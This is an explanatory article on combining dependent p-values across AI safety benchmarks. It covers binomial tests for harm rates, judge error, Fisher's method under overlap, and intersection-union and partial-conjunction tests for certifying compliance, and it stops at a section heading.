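# Combining dependent p-values across AI safety benchmarks: when the combined test is valid and what it shows

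## What does a p-value from a safety benchmark measure, and why combine several?

Combining p-values turns the results of several hypothesis tests into one result. Statisticians have done this since Ronald Fisher's work in the 1930s, mostly to pool separate experiments. In AI safety, it is useful when an evaluator runs one language model through many benchmarks, obtains a p-value from each, and wants a single answer about whether the model stays within its safety limits. The benchmarks often overlap. They may share prompts, use the same automated judge, or score the same responses in different ways, and their p-values then tend to rise and fall together. Fisher's method assumes the p-values are independent. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2018) shows that multiplying the average of the p-values by a suitable constant gives a valid p-value however the inputs depend on one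 another.

A safety benchmark is a set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring a model's responses. An item is one prompt or task together with the score the model's response received. AdvBench, a public prompt set, has 520 items. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) describes how staff at the large laboratories routinely assemble adversarial prompts, score the responses for harmfulness, compare the outcome with earlier models or a threshold, and publish it as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. Kaur also warns against treating the resulting harm rate as a property of the model alone. A stricter scoring rule or more skilful elicitation of harm changes the rate even when the model stays the same, so a limit such as "at most 5% harmful responses" makes sense only for a stated procedure.

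### One p-value from start to finish

Suppose a benchmark has 400 prompts, the limit is 5% harmful responses, and the model gives 36 harmful responses, or 9%. A model whose true rate is 5% could also give this many by chance. The p-value from a hypothesis test is the probability that such a model would give 36 or more harmful responses.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the evaluator will keep unless the data speak strongly against it. Here the null hypothesis is that the model's true rate of harmful responses, θ, is 5% or less. Because this null hypothesis has the model meeting its limit, the test is a test for a breach, and rejection is evidence that the model exceeds the limit. If each response is harmful with probability θ, independently of the others, the number X of harmful responses follows the binomial distribution:

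P(X = k) = C(400, k) · θ^k · (1 − θ)^(400 − k)

where C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 400. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one, here 36 or more. Since the null hypothesis covers every θ up to 0.05, there are many such probabilities, and the standard rule, which Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, sets out, is to take the largest. The chance of 36 or more grows with θ, so the largest value is at θ = 0.05. A model exactly at the limit would give 20 harmful responses on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. The probability of exactly 36 is then 0.00028, of exactly 37 it is 0.00015, of exactly 38 it is 0.00007, and the sum over 36 and everything above it is 0.00057. A model at the limit would do this badly about once in 1,750 runs.

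A p-value is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true, the probability that it falls at or below t is at most t, for every t between 0 and 1. The evaluator fixes a significance level α in advance, commonly 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below α. In the example, the evaluator rejects at 28 or more harmful responses, because a model at the limit produces 28 or more with probability 0.048 and 27 or more with probability 0.073. The false-alarm rate, which is the probability that a test for a breach rejects although the model meets its limit, is therefore at most 4.8%.

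Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, and it depends on how large the breach is. With 400 prompts, the test detects a breach more than nine times in ten if the model's true rate is 9%, slightly more than half the time if it is 7%, and less than one time in four if it is 6%. A single benchmark of this size therefore often misses modest breaches, which is one reason to pool several.

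People commonly misread p-values in three ways. The value 0.00057 is a probability calculated on the assumption that the model is exactly at its limit, not the probability that the model meets the limit. A small p-value also doesn't imply a large breach. A model with 2,120 harmful responses to 40,000 prompts has a rate of 5.3%, barely over the limit, and a p-value of about 0.003. Finally, a large p-value doesn't show that a model meets its limit. Hemerik writes that when a test fails to reject the null hypothesis, the analyst makes no claim. An evaluator who wants positive evidence of safety has to test for compliance by reversing the null hypothesis. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes as its null hypothesis that the failure rate is at or above the tolerated level, and certifies the model only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

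### What is random in a benchmark result

The binomial calculation assumes that the 36 could have been a different number. The list of prompts is fixed, so it is reasonable to ask what could have changed the number.

One answer is to treat a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes. A different sample would have given a different count, and the test then concerns the model's rate over the whole population. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in *New Report*, which announces its February 2026 guidance. The announcement distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from "generalized accuracy" (performance across the wider universe of similar questions) and warns that the two need different calculations of uncertainty.

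The model's responses also vary. A language model usually samples its words, so the same prompt may draw a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a single score accordingly:

total variance = variance between prompts of the expected score + average variance of the score on a fixed prompt

Benchmarks differ in how much of the total variance comes from the choice of questions and how much from the sampling of answers. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of success on a question is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shares are one third and two thirds. Asking each question K times instead of once then multiplies the total variance by (1 + 2/K)/3, so four answers per question halve it. No number of repetitions can bring it below a third of its original value, because repetition doesn't reduce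 the variance from the choice of questions.

Whether the p-value applies depends on which of these the evaluator has in mind. Suppose the model always answers a given prompt the same way, and 36 of the 400 prompts produce harm. If the evaluator cares only about those 400 prompts, perhaps because they are the exact requests a regulator has forbidden, the rate is known to be 9% and there is nothing to test. The p-value of 0.00057 is still valid for an evaluator who treats the prompts as independent draws from a population. The binomial calculation is exact for that purpose, provided each prompt gets one response, because it accounts for randomness in both the choice of prompt and the response.

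The judge is a further source of error. Many benchmarks rely on another language model to label responses as harmful or harmless, and it makes mistakes. Feng and colleagues describe such a judge by its true positive rate (TPR), the probability that it flags a response that is really harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR), the probability that it flags a harmless one. A limit α on the true rate then corresponds to a limit on the flagged rate of

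α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

If a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones, a 5% limit on harmful responses becomes a limit of 0.03 + 0.87 × 0.05 = 7.35% on flagged responses. A model exactly at the limit would then collect about 29 flags in 400 responses rather than 20. If the 36 "harmful responses" were actually 36 flags from this judge, the p-value would be about 0.12 instead of 0.00057, even though the count is the same. A p-value from a benchmark therefore cannot be interpreted until the evaluator has specified whether the prompts, the responses, the judge's labels or some combination of these are treated as random.

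### Ten benchmarks and one verdict

Evaluators usually use more than one benchmark. The invented results below are a running example. One model was tested on ten safety benchmarks, each with its own limit, and each p-value comes from a test of whether the model breached that limit.

| Benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.300 |

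Seven of the ten p-values are at or below 0.05. The 5% false-alarm rate applies to each test separately, so counting these rejections isn't enough to conclude that the model has failed seven benchmarks. If the model met all ten limits and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one rejection would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Under those conditions, a laboratory that held back a release whenever any p-value was at or below 0.05 would hold back about two in five safe models.

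A joint test avoids this by testing a single hypothesis, the global null, which is that all ten null hypotheses are true. Here, that means the model meets every limit. The evaluator can hold the joint test's false-alarm rate, the probability of rejecting the global null when the model meets every limit, at 5% for the whole suite. The joint test may also have more power. Hemerik points out that the data can suffice to reject the global null even when they do not suffice to reject any individual hypothesis, so middling p-values such as 0.03, 0.035 and 0.05 may together be stronger evidence than any one of them alone.

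How much more depends on whether the p-values are independent, meaning that knowing some of them gives no information about the others. Suppose the model is exactly at every limit and each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the tests are independent, seven or more of the ten p-values would be at or below 0.05 in about one in 12 million suites. If the ten benchmarks were instead one benchmark under ten names, all ten p-values would be at or below 0.05 in one suite in 20. The ten p-values in the table differ, so the benchmarks are not identical, but the table doesn't show how strongly their p-values depend on each other.

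In 1958, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished tests "in parallel", which all use the same evidence, from tests "in series", which use separate bodies of evidence that an analyst may reasonably judge to be independent. Two judges scoring one set of responses give tests in parallel. Two benchmarks with separately drawn prompts, fresh responses and human scorers working independently come close to tests in series. Testing the same model does not by itself make the benchmarks dependent, because the model is fixed and only the prompts, responses and scoring vary by chance. But if benchmarks share a judge and the evaluator has overestimated its reliability, that mistake can push many p-values in the same direction. A real suite may well include a few benchmarks that reuse prompts, others that share only a judge, and some with little in common.

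Vovk, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, discuss Good's distinction and give a reason for caution about assuming tests in series. A joint test that relies on independence is in effect a test of both the global null and independence. When it rejects, either may be false, and the analyst can't tell which from a single set of p-values. Vovk, Wang and Wang conclude that such a test needs convincing evidence of independence. For safety benchmarks, a rejection might mean that the model is unsafe or only that the ten benchmarks resemble one another.

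### How evaluators summarise suites today

Most published summaries avoid the difficulty by reporting average scores instead of running a joint test. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported each model's average score on Stanford's HELM AIR benchmark, along with its averages for four kinds of risk. GPT-5 scores higher than Claude 4.5 Sonnet overall (0.93 against 0.90) but lower on content safety (0.83 against 0.88). The table gives no standard errors or limits, so a reader can rank the models but cannot tell whether either has breached a limit. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, runs a similar public dashboard. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the dashboard ranks models by their average score across a set of benchmarks, and its Risk Index covers six tests for high-risk behaviour.

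Joint tests have been used elsewhere in language model research. *You've Changed* (2025) uses Fisher's method to detect whether a provider has altered a model behind its interface, and assumes that the tests it combines are independent. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the present problem. It compares 15 models on code completion in four programming languages and combines the p-values with Daniel Wilson's harmonic mean method. Vovk, Wang and Wang say this method needs adjustment to be valid under every form of dependence.

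*DHP Benchmark* (2024), a study of language models as graders of text, chooses the harmonic mean because its p-values come from the same data and are dependent. But its unweighted formula is 1 divided by the sum of the reciprocals 1/p, which is the harmonic mean divided by the number of tests. Under that formula, two p-values of 0.04 combine to 0.02, so repeating a test appears to double the strength of the evidence.

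None of these three is a safety evaluation, and none uses calibrated averaging. Calibrated averaging here means Vovk and Wang's procedure of multiplying a mean of the p-values by a constant that guarantees validity under any dependence. Searches of the preprint literature found no published safety evaluation that uses it.

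## If the combined test rejects, what has been shown about the model's safety?

In the running example, each of the ten p-values comes from a test for a breach of one limit, so the global null is that the model meets all ten limits. Bonferroni's test, a simple joint test, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of benchmarks, K. This gives 10 × 0.004 = 0.04, so the evaluator rejects the global null at the 5% level. The rejection is evidence that the model breaches at least one limit, but it does not show how many limits the model breaches or by how much.

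Medical researchers have long faced this restriction when pooling trials. In *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviewers of medical studies, McKenzie and Brennan (2024) write that combining p-values can establish only that an effect exists in at least one study, and that a single study may be enough to cause the rejection.

The evaluator needs a further procedure to name the benchmark at fault. Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with α/K, the next smallest with α/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In the running example, 0.004 is below 0.05/10 = 0.005, but 0.010 is above 0.05/9 = 0.0056, so the evaluator can name only benchmark 1. Sometimes the combined test rejects but Holm's procedure identifies no benchmark. If all ten p-values were 0.02, twice their average would be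 0.04 and calibrated averaging would reject the global null, but Holm's procedure would stop at the first step. The evaluator would then have evidence of a breach somewhere in the suite but no statistical basis for naming any one benchmark.

A single faulty benchmark can also produce the rejection. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, compare two invented sets of five p-values. One set has a value of 10⁻²⁰⁰ and four values between 0.4 and 0.7, and the other has five values between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶. Fisher's method gives the first set the smaller combined p-value, although the extreme value may come from a technical fault in one study. In a safety suite, the fault might be a judge that flags every refusal containing a chemical name.

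### When a test for a breach does not reject

A test for a breach that fails to reject doesn't show that the model is safe. On the 400-prompt benchmark with a 5% limit, that test rejects at 28 or more harmful responses. A test for compliance on the same benchmark has the null hypothesis that the rate is 5% or more. Its p-value is the probability that a model at exactly 5% gives no more harmful responses than the evaluator observed. That probability is 0.036 for 12 harmful responses and 0.061 for 13, so the test for compliance rejects at 12 or fewer. For counts from 13 to 27, neither test rejects, and the data don't show whether the model meets its limit.

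Treating non-rejection as a pass also rewards poor measurement. A model whose true rate is 7% passes the test for a breach slightly less than half the time with 400 prompts, and about 85% of the time with 40. Under the test for compliance, poor measurement makes passing harder. With 400 prompts, that test clears the 7% model less than once in a thousand runs. With 40 prompts, it can't clear any model, because even a model at the limit gives no harmful responses in 13% of runs.

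Ordinary benchmarks have too few prompts to establish very low limits on a model's harm rate. If a model gives no harmful responses to 400 prompts, the evaluator can rule out only harm rates of about 0.75% or higher at the 5% level. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes roughly 30,000 prompts with no harmful responses. Kaur proves more generally that when the true harm rate in a category is below a minimum that depends on the safety threshold and the number of trials the evaluator can run, finding no harm can't be informative evidence of safety, however diverse the prompts. Kaur concludes that certification should then rest on other kinds of evidence.

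*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data has dropped by more than a set margin. The null hypothesis is that it has. If the test rejects, the output is "suitable"; otherwise it is "inconclusive". There is no "unsuitable" output, because failing to show that the drop is within the margin doesn't show that it exceeds the margin.

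### Combining tests for compliance

Suppose the evaluator reverses the individual null hypotheses, so that each benchmark tests for compliance, and combines the p-values. The global null is now that the model breaches every limit. Rejecting it shows only that the model complies on at least one benchmark, which is not enough to justify releasing the model.

Brain-imaging researchers made this mistake for years. SPM, a widely used software package, offered a joint test for finding brain areas active in both of two tasks, but the test's null hypothesis was that the area was active in neither. Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, surveyed published work and found that researchers very often took a rejection as evidence of activity in both.

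The error can be large. Vovk and Wang's simplest rule, twice the arithmetic mean, gives a valid p-value for the global null under any dependence. Suppose an evaluator uses it to clear models at the 5% level. One model complies so clearly on K − 1 benchmarks that their p-values are practically 0. On the remaining benchmark it sits exactly at its limit, which the null hypothesis counts as a breach, so that p-value, U, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Twice the average is then about 2U/K, and the evaluator clears the model whenever

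2U/K ≤ 0.05, that is, whenever U ≤ 0.05K/2.

The false-clearance rate is therefore 0.05K/2, capped at 100%. It is 5% for two benchmarks, 25% for ten, 50% for twenty and 100% for forty or more. Above forty, the severity of the breach hardly matters. With 41 benchmarks, a model could give a harmful response to every prompt in one of them, for a p-value of 1, and twice the average p-value would still be about 2/41, or 0.049.

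This is consistent with the proof that twice the average p-value is valid. The proof limits the probability of rejecting when all K null hypotheses are true, and here K − 1 of them are false, so rejecting is correct. The mistake is to treat the rejection as clearing the model. Other joint tests of the global null, such as Bonferroni's rule and Fisher's method, do worse. Both respond to very small p-values, so with even one p-value near 0 they would reject, and this model would be cleared, practically every time.

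A less extreme case is easier to overlook. The following p-values, also invented, come from tests for compliance on ten benchmarks:

0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009, 0.020, 0.190

Twice the average p-value is 0.047, so calibrated averaging rejects the global null at the 5% level. But the evidence for compliance on the tenth benchmark is weak, because a model exactly at that benchmark's limit would produce a result this good or better 19% of the time.

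### A test for safety on every benchmark

To support the claim that a model complies on every benchmark, the evaluator needs to reject the null hypothesis that the model breaches at least one limit. The intersection-union test uses this null hypothesis. It gets its name because the null hypothesis is the union of the K individual null hypotheses, while the claim is the intersection of the K individual claims. The combined p-value is the largest of the K p-values, and the evaluator clears the model only if that value is at or below α.

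The proof takes two lines. Suppose the model breaches at least one limit, and let j be a benchmark whose limit it breaches. The largest p-value can be at or below α only if p_j is, so

P(largest p-value ≤ α) ≤ P(p_j ≤ α) ≤ α.

The second inequality is the definition of a valid p-value. The proof doesn't use the joint distribution of the p-values, so the test doesn't require them to be independent. The test also doesn't divide α by K. Bonferroni's rule does so because any one small p-value is enough to reject, which gives K chances of a false rejection. In the intersection-union test, a false rejection requires a breaching model to pass every benchmark, including the one on which it breaches, so extra benchmarks can't make it more likely. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) contains the same proof, for choosing model settings that must satisfy several risk limits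 at once.

Drug regulation has a close parallel. For some diseases, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a drug effective only if it works on several measures, according to its guidance to companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the headache and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. The FDA does not ask for a multiple-testing correction in these cases, because the drug must succeed on every measure.

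In the ten-benchmark example above, the largest p-value is 0.190, so the evaluator doesn't clear the model.

### Two certification procedures for language models and their upgrades

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, use the intersection-union test to decide whether to replace a deployed model with a newer one. They divide the evaluation into "slices", such as languages, tasks or groups of customers, and set a tolerance for each, which is the largest drop in average score they would accept. Both models answer the same test examples. For each slice, the null hypothesis is that the new model's score has dropped by the tolerance or more. The new model replaces the old one only if the largest p-value across the slices is at or below 0.05.

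Their main simulation has 32 slices with 512 examples each. The new model is better than the old one on 31 slices, but on the last it drops by 0.022, slightly more than the permitted 0.020. Over 20,000 trials, the intersection-union test released this model 2.6% of the time. A rule that releases a model unless some slice shows a statistically significant drop released it 99.7% of the time. With a single slice, that rule already wrongly released the model in 92.7% of trials. Its error rate rose with more slices because it used a stricter threshold for each one to avoid false alarms, which made harm harder to detect. In further runs where the slices shared half or all of their random variation, the intersection-union test's release rate stayed below 5%, as the proof requires.

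A correction is still necessary when developers try several candidate models. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the tolerance allows, and released any that passed an uncorrected test. They released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing α by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. The divisor stays the same however many slices each candidate has to pass.

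There is much less evidence of how the procedure performs on real models. The paper contains no test on a large language model. Its experiments used small neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, with the ten digit classes as the slices. In every run the test failed and the old model stayed, even in a follow-up where further training had raised average accuracy from about 94.8% to 95.9%. The test failed because there was too little data. Each class had only 35 to 37 test images, and the p-values came from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any score with a known range but is often loose. By the paper's general formula for scores between 0 and 1, 36 images and a tolerance of 3 points would require an observed gain of about 38 percentage points, which is impossible when the old model is already 95% accurate.

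*StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) chooses among 24 language model configurations, made up of six open-weight models, each run with two system prompts and two sampling settings. The test prompts come from 11 public benchmarks in five equally weighted domains, which are safety, toxicity, truthfulness, refusal calibration and factuality. Three judge models score each response from 0 to 100, and the combined score is lower when they disagree. The test concerns the lower tail of these scores because an average can hide rare bad failures. For each configuration, *StepCOPS* uses 4,000 prompts to propose a floor, then uses 2,500 fresh prompts to test the null hypothesis that at least 10% of responses score below it. Holm's procedure corrects for testing 24 configurations, and the one with the highest certified floor is selected.

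In a worked example, the winning configuration had a proposed floor of 62.4, and 209 of its 2,500 responses scored lower, compared with the 250 expected if exactly 10% fell below the floor. The p-value of 0.0029 was above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0021 but below the threshold of 0.0033 that applied at that step of Holm's procedure. Over 500 repetitions, the certified floor was correct for the chosen configuration 96.4% of the time, against a target of 95%, and the procedure selected no configuration in 2.4% of cases. Choosing by average score gave a much worse tail, as the configuration with the highest average, 82.4, ranked eighteenth of the 24 by its lowest tenth of scores.

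Shihab and colleagues also require their main conclusions to hold in all five domains as well as in the mixture, so that a failing domain isn't missed when the overall result is good. But this is a rule for reporting, and the certificate covers only the mixture. With five equally weighted domains, half the responses in the safety domain could fall below the floor while only 10% of all responses did, if none fell below it elsewhere. Certifying every domain would require testing the floor separately in each, with about 500 prompts per domain, and taking the largest p-value. The guarantee also applies to the judges' scores, not to actual harm. In the safety domain, the judges passed 6.7% of the responses that the benchmarks' own evaluators counted as failures.

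### The cost in power

The intersection-union test controls the false-clearance rate at any K, but it becomes less likely to clear a safe model as K grows. Suppose a model has a true rate of 2% on every benchmark, and each benchmark has 400 prompts and a 5% limit. The model passes the compliance test on any one benchmark 94% of the time. If the tests are independent, it passes all of ten about 53% of the time and all of forty about 8% of the time. Positive dependence between benchmarks reduces this loss, because a model that passes one is more likely to pass the others. A wider margin below the limit helps more. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass all forty about 99% of the time.

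More prompts also help, and the number required grows slowly with K. Zhang and colleagues derive a sufficient sample size from Hoeffding's inequality:

n ≥ W²/(2γ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

where W is the width of the score's range, γ is the model's margin below the limit, and 1 − β is the desired probability of clearing it on all K benchmarks. For harm scored as 0 or 1, a margin of 3 percentage points, α = 0.05 and an 80% chance of clearance, the formula gives about 5,000 prompts for one benchmark, 7,600 each for ten and 9,000 each for forty. These figures are far higher than the exact binomial test needs, but they show the pattern: K enters only through a logarithm.

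The test can also be stricter than its nominal level. In an example from *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), a guide to planning trials with several outcomes, two independent tests both have true null hypotheses, and the chance of rejecting both is α², or 0.25% at the 5% level. Some statisticians therefore suggest a looser threshold for each test, and *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) allows this as a remedy for low power. The FDA rejects even an increase from 0.05 to 0.06 or 0.07. For safety benchmarks, the FDA's position is sounder. If a model breaches one limit and easily complies with the rest, its chance of clearance is roughly the threshold for that benchmark, so loosening the threshold raises the false-clearance rate by the same amount.

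### Complying on at least u of K benchmarks

Between "at least one" and "every one" lies a range of intermediate claims. Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller introduced tests for them in 2008 under the name partial conjunction. The claim is that the model complies on at least u of the K benchmarks, and the null hypothesis is that it complies on fewer than u. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, recommend the following p-value when the datasets may be dependent:

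(K − u + 1) · p₍ᵤ₎

where p₍ᵤ₎ is the u-th smallest of the K p-values. Setting u = 1 gives Bonferroni's rule, and u = K gives the largest p-value, as in the intersection-union test.

The formula is valid under any dependence. If the model complies on fewer than u benchmarks, it breaches at least K − u + 1 limits, so we can form a group of K − u + 1 breached benchmarks. The combined p-value is at or below α only if at least u of the individual p-values are at or below α/(K − u + 1). Only u − 1 benchmarks are outside the group, so at least one of these p-values must come from inside it. Each benchmark in the group has a probability of at most α/(K − u + 1) of producing such a p-value, so the probability that at least one does is at most α.

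For the ten compliance p-values above, the results are:

| u | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u-th smallest p-value | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Combined p-value | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.190 |

At the 5% level, the evaluator can state that the model complies on at least nine of the ten benchmarks. Trying each u in turn and reporting the largest that succeeds needs no further correction if the evaluator stops at the first failure. Here, Holm's procedure also identifies the nine benchmarks, so the evaluator knows which one is in doubt. This matters because a laboratory may accept doubt about a benchmark on rude replies but not about one on biological weapons.

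The evaluator can use the same formula to count breaches. In the running example, the combined p-value is 0.04 for at least one breach and 9 × 0.010 = 0.09 for at least two, so the evaluator can claim only one, even though seven p-values are at or below 0.05. A version based on Fisher's method would support a claim of at least seven breaches, but only if the ten tests were independent. To see what happens when they aren't, Dror and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons with no real differences, about two thirds of them in correlated groups. Counting the p-values at or below 0.05 overstated the number of real differences in 94% of runs, compared with 23% for the Fisher version and 4.6% for the Bonferroni version.

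When a partial conjunction test rejects, it gives evidence about how many benchmarks the model passes, but not how comfortably it passes them. Wang and Owen illustrate this with two further sets of five p-values, tested for at least four real effects. One set has three p-values of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, one of 0.049 and one of 0.8, while the other has four of 0.048 and one of 0.8. The second set gives a slightly smaller combined p-value because the calculation doesn't use the three extreme values in the first.

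### Limits on an average

An evaluator might also object that "safe on every benchmark" is the wrong standard. If the benchmarks sample different parts of one kind of harm, and their weights match how often users make each kind of request, then the weighted average of the harm rates is the share of all requests that end in harm. For many everyday harms, a regulator may care about this average most. It can also be measured more precisely than the rate on a single benchmark. With ten independent benchmarks of 400 prompts each and a 5% limit on their average, a model would pass a test for compliance if its observed average were about 4.4% or less, whereas it would need 3% or less to pass on a single benchmark with the same limit.

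The FDA accepts similar reasoning for drugs. A heart drug trial may count heart attacks, strokes and deaths together, because each may be too rare to study alone. The agency adds that the combined result is a fair indicator only when the components have similar clinical importance. Otherwise a drug could reduce the minor events, increase the serious ones, and still look beneficial overall. Safety averages can mislead in the same way. A model with a harm rate of 1% on nine benchmarks and 30% on the tenth averages 3.9%, which meets a 5% limit on the average.

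To test such a claim, the evaluator needs a null hypothesis about the average itself:

w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_Kθ_K ≥ θ₀

where θ_k is the true harm rate on benchmark k, the weights w_k add up to 1, and θ₀ is the limit on the average. The evaluator must fix the weights and the limit before seeing the results. The test then compares the observed weighted average with its standard error, which has to include the covariances between benchmarks that share prompts or responses.

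An average of p-values can't replace this calculation. A p-value depends on the number of prompts as well as on the harm rate, so averaging p-values doesn't average the rates. McKenzie and Brennan likewise write that combined p-values from medical trials carry no information about effect size, and that estimating an average effect requires each study's estimate and its variance.

Evaluators can also set limits on both the individual benchmarks and the average. Zhang and colleagues note that a new model could be slightly worse on every slice, within the tolerance, and so be worse on average. They suggest adding a requirement on the average. For a safety suite, a laboratory might require a harm rate below 8% on every benchmark and below 4% on average. The evaluator would then have K + 1 p-values, one for each benchmark and one for the average, and would clear the model only if the largest was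 at or below α.

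## Why does Fisher's method fail when benchmarks overlap?

Bonferroni's test, which uses only the smallest p-value, gives 0.04 in the running example. Fisher's method uses all ten p-values and, assuming the benchmarks are independent, gives a combined p-value of about 4 in 10 million. If the benchmarks overlap, that figure can be too small by a factor of tens of thousands.

### How the method works

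Fisher's method multiplies the p-values together and calculates how often chance alone would make the product that small. The product isn't itself a p-value, because multiplying numbers below 1 gives a small result even when nothing is wrong. Ten p-values of 0.5, for example, multiply to about 0.001.

Suppose the model is exactly at its limit on one benchmark, so that the p-value U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For any x of 0 or more,

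P(−2 ln U ≥ x) = P(U ≤ e^(−x/2)) = e^(−x/2)

This is the upper tail of a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. A chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables, so adding independent chi-squared variables adds up their degrees of freedom. If the K benchmarks are independent and the model is exactly at every limit, Fisher's statistic

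X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_K)

therefore has a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom. The combined p-value is the probability that such a variable is at least as large as the observed X²:

e^(−X²/2) · [1 + (X²/2) + (X²/2)²/2! + … + (X²/2)^(K−1)/(K−1)!]

The first factor is the product of the p-values, and the bracket corrects it for the number of tests. In the running example, the logarithms of the p-values add up to −33.94, so X² is 67.9 on 20 degrees of freedom, far above the 5% threshold of 31.4. The product is 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and the bracket is about 2.2 × 10⁸, so the combined p-value is 4.0 × 10⁻⁷.

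The derivation assumes that the p-values are uniform and independent. Real benchmark p-values aren't exactly uniform, because they come from whole-number counts and a model may be well below its limits. But for any valid p-value, the probability that −2 ln p reaches x is at most e^(−x/2), so X² tends to be smaller than it would be with uniform p-values, and the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% if the p-values are independent. This bound doesn't protect against dependence, which can raise the rate above 5%.

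### One benchmark counted several times

The extreme case is a suite in which all K benchmarks are the same benchmark under different names. Every p-value then equals the same U, and X² = −2K ln U. If c is the 5% threshold for 2K degrees of freedom, Fisher's method rejects when

U ≤ e^(−c/(2K))

Because U is uniform, the right-hand side is also the false-alarm rate for a model exactly at its limit.

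| Copies of the benchmark, K | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold for X² | 6.0 | 9.5 | 18.3 | 31.4 | 124.3 |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 5% | 9% | 16% | 21% | 29% |

As K grows, the rate approaches 1/e, or about 37%.

The increase occurs because X² varies more when benchmarks overlap. Each term −2 ln U has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so X² has a mean of 2K however the benchmarks depend on each other. Its variance is 4K when they are independent and 4K² when they are identical. For ten benchmarks, the mean is 20, and the standard deviation is 6.3 if they are independent and 20 if they are identical. The threshold of 31.4 is therefore 1.8 standard deviations above the mean for independent benchmarks but only 0.6 for identical ones, so X² exceeds it by chance far more often when the benchmarks are identical.

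### Partial overlap

Real benchmarks overlap only in part. In *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing*, Yang and Xue (2026) simulated Fisher's method in a setting much like a benchmark suite. Each test had 400 pass/fail observations, and every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.5. The true pass rate was one half, so the null hypothesis was true. At a nominal level of 5%, Fisher's method wrongly rejected it in 30.7% of runs with 100 tests, 36.6% with 400 and 38.6% with 800.

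A stricter significance level hardly helped. At a nominal level of 0.1%, Fisher's method still rejected the null hypothesis in 20.9% of runs with 100 tests and 34.5% of runs with 800. An evaluator can't correct for overlap by requiring a smaller Fisher p-value unless the new level accounts for the dependence.

Partly correlated tests can produce more false alarms than identical ones. With 800 identical tests, the false-alarm rate at the 5% level would be about 35%, lower than the 38.6% for partly correlated tests. When many tests share a moderate correlation, their independent parts largely cancel in the sum and the shared part remains. Fisher's method then rejects whenever the shared part lifts the average term slightly above its mean of 2. A single term exceeds 2 only 37% of the time, because its distribution has a long upper tail that pulls up the mean. The average of many partly correlated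 terms has a more symmetrical distribution, so it exceeds 2 more often.

Yang and Xue also varied the correlation while keeping the number of tests at 400. At zero correlation the rejection rate was 5.0%, as it should be, which rules out the pass/fail data as the cause of the inflation. At a correlation of 0.2 the rate was 30.8%. The inflation also depends on which tests are correlated. In another simulation, with normally distributed test statistics, each test had a correlation of 0.2 with its immediate neighbours, 0.04 with the next ones, and less beyond that. The rejection rate was then 8.3%. In a safety suite, a judge whose errors affect every benchmark would produce correlations like those in the first simulation, while reusing a few prompts between pairs of benchmarks would produce correlations closer to those in the second.

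### What a rejection refutes

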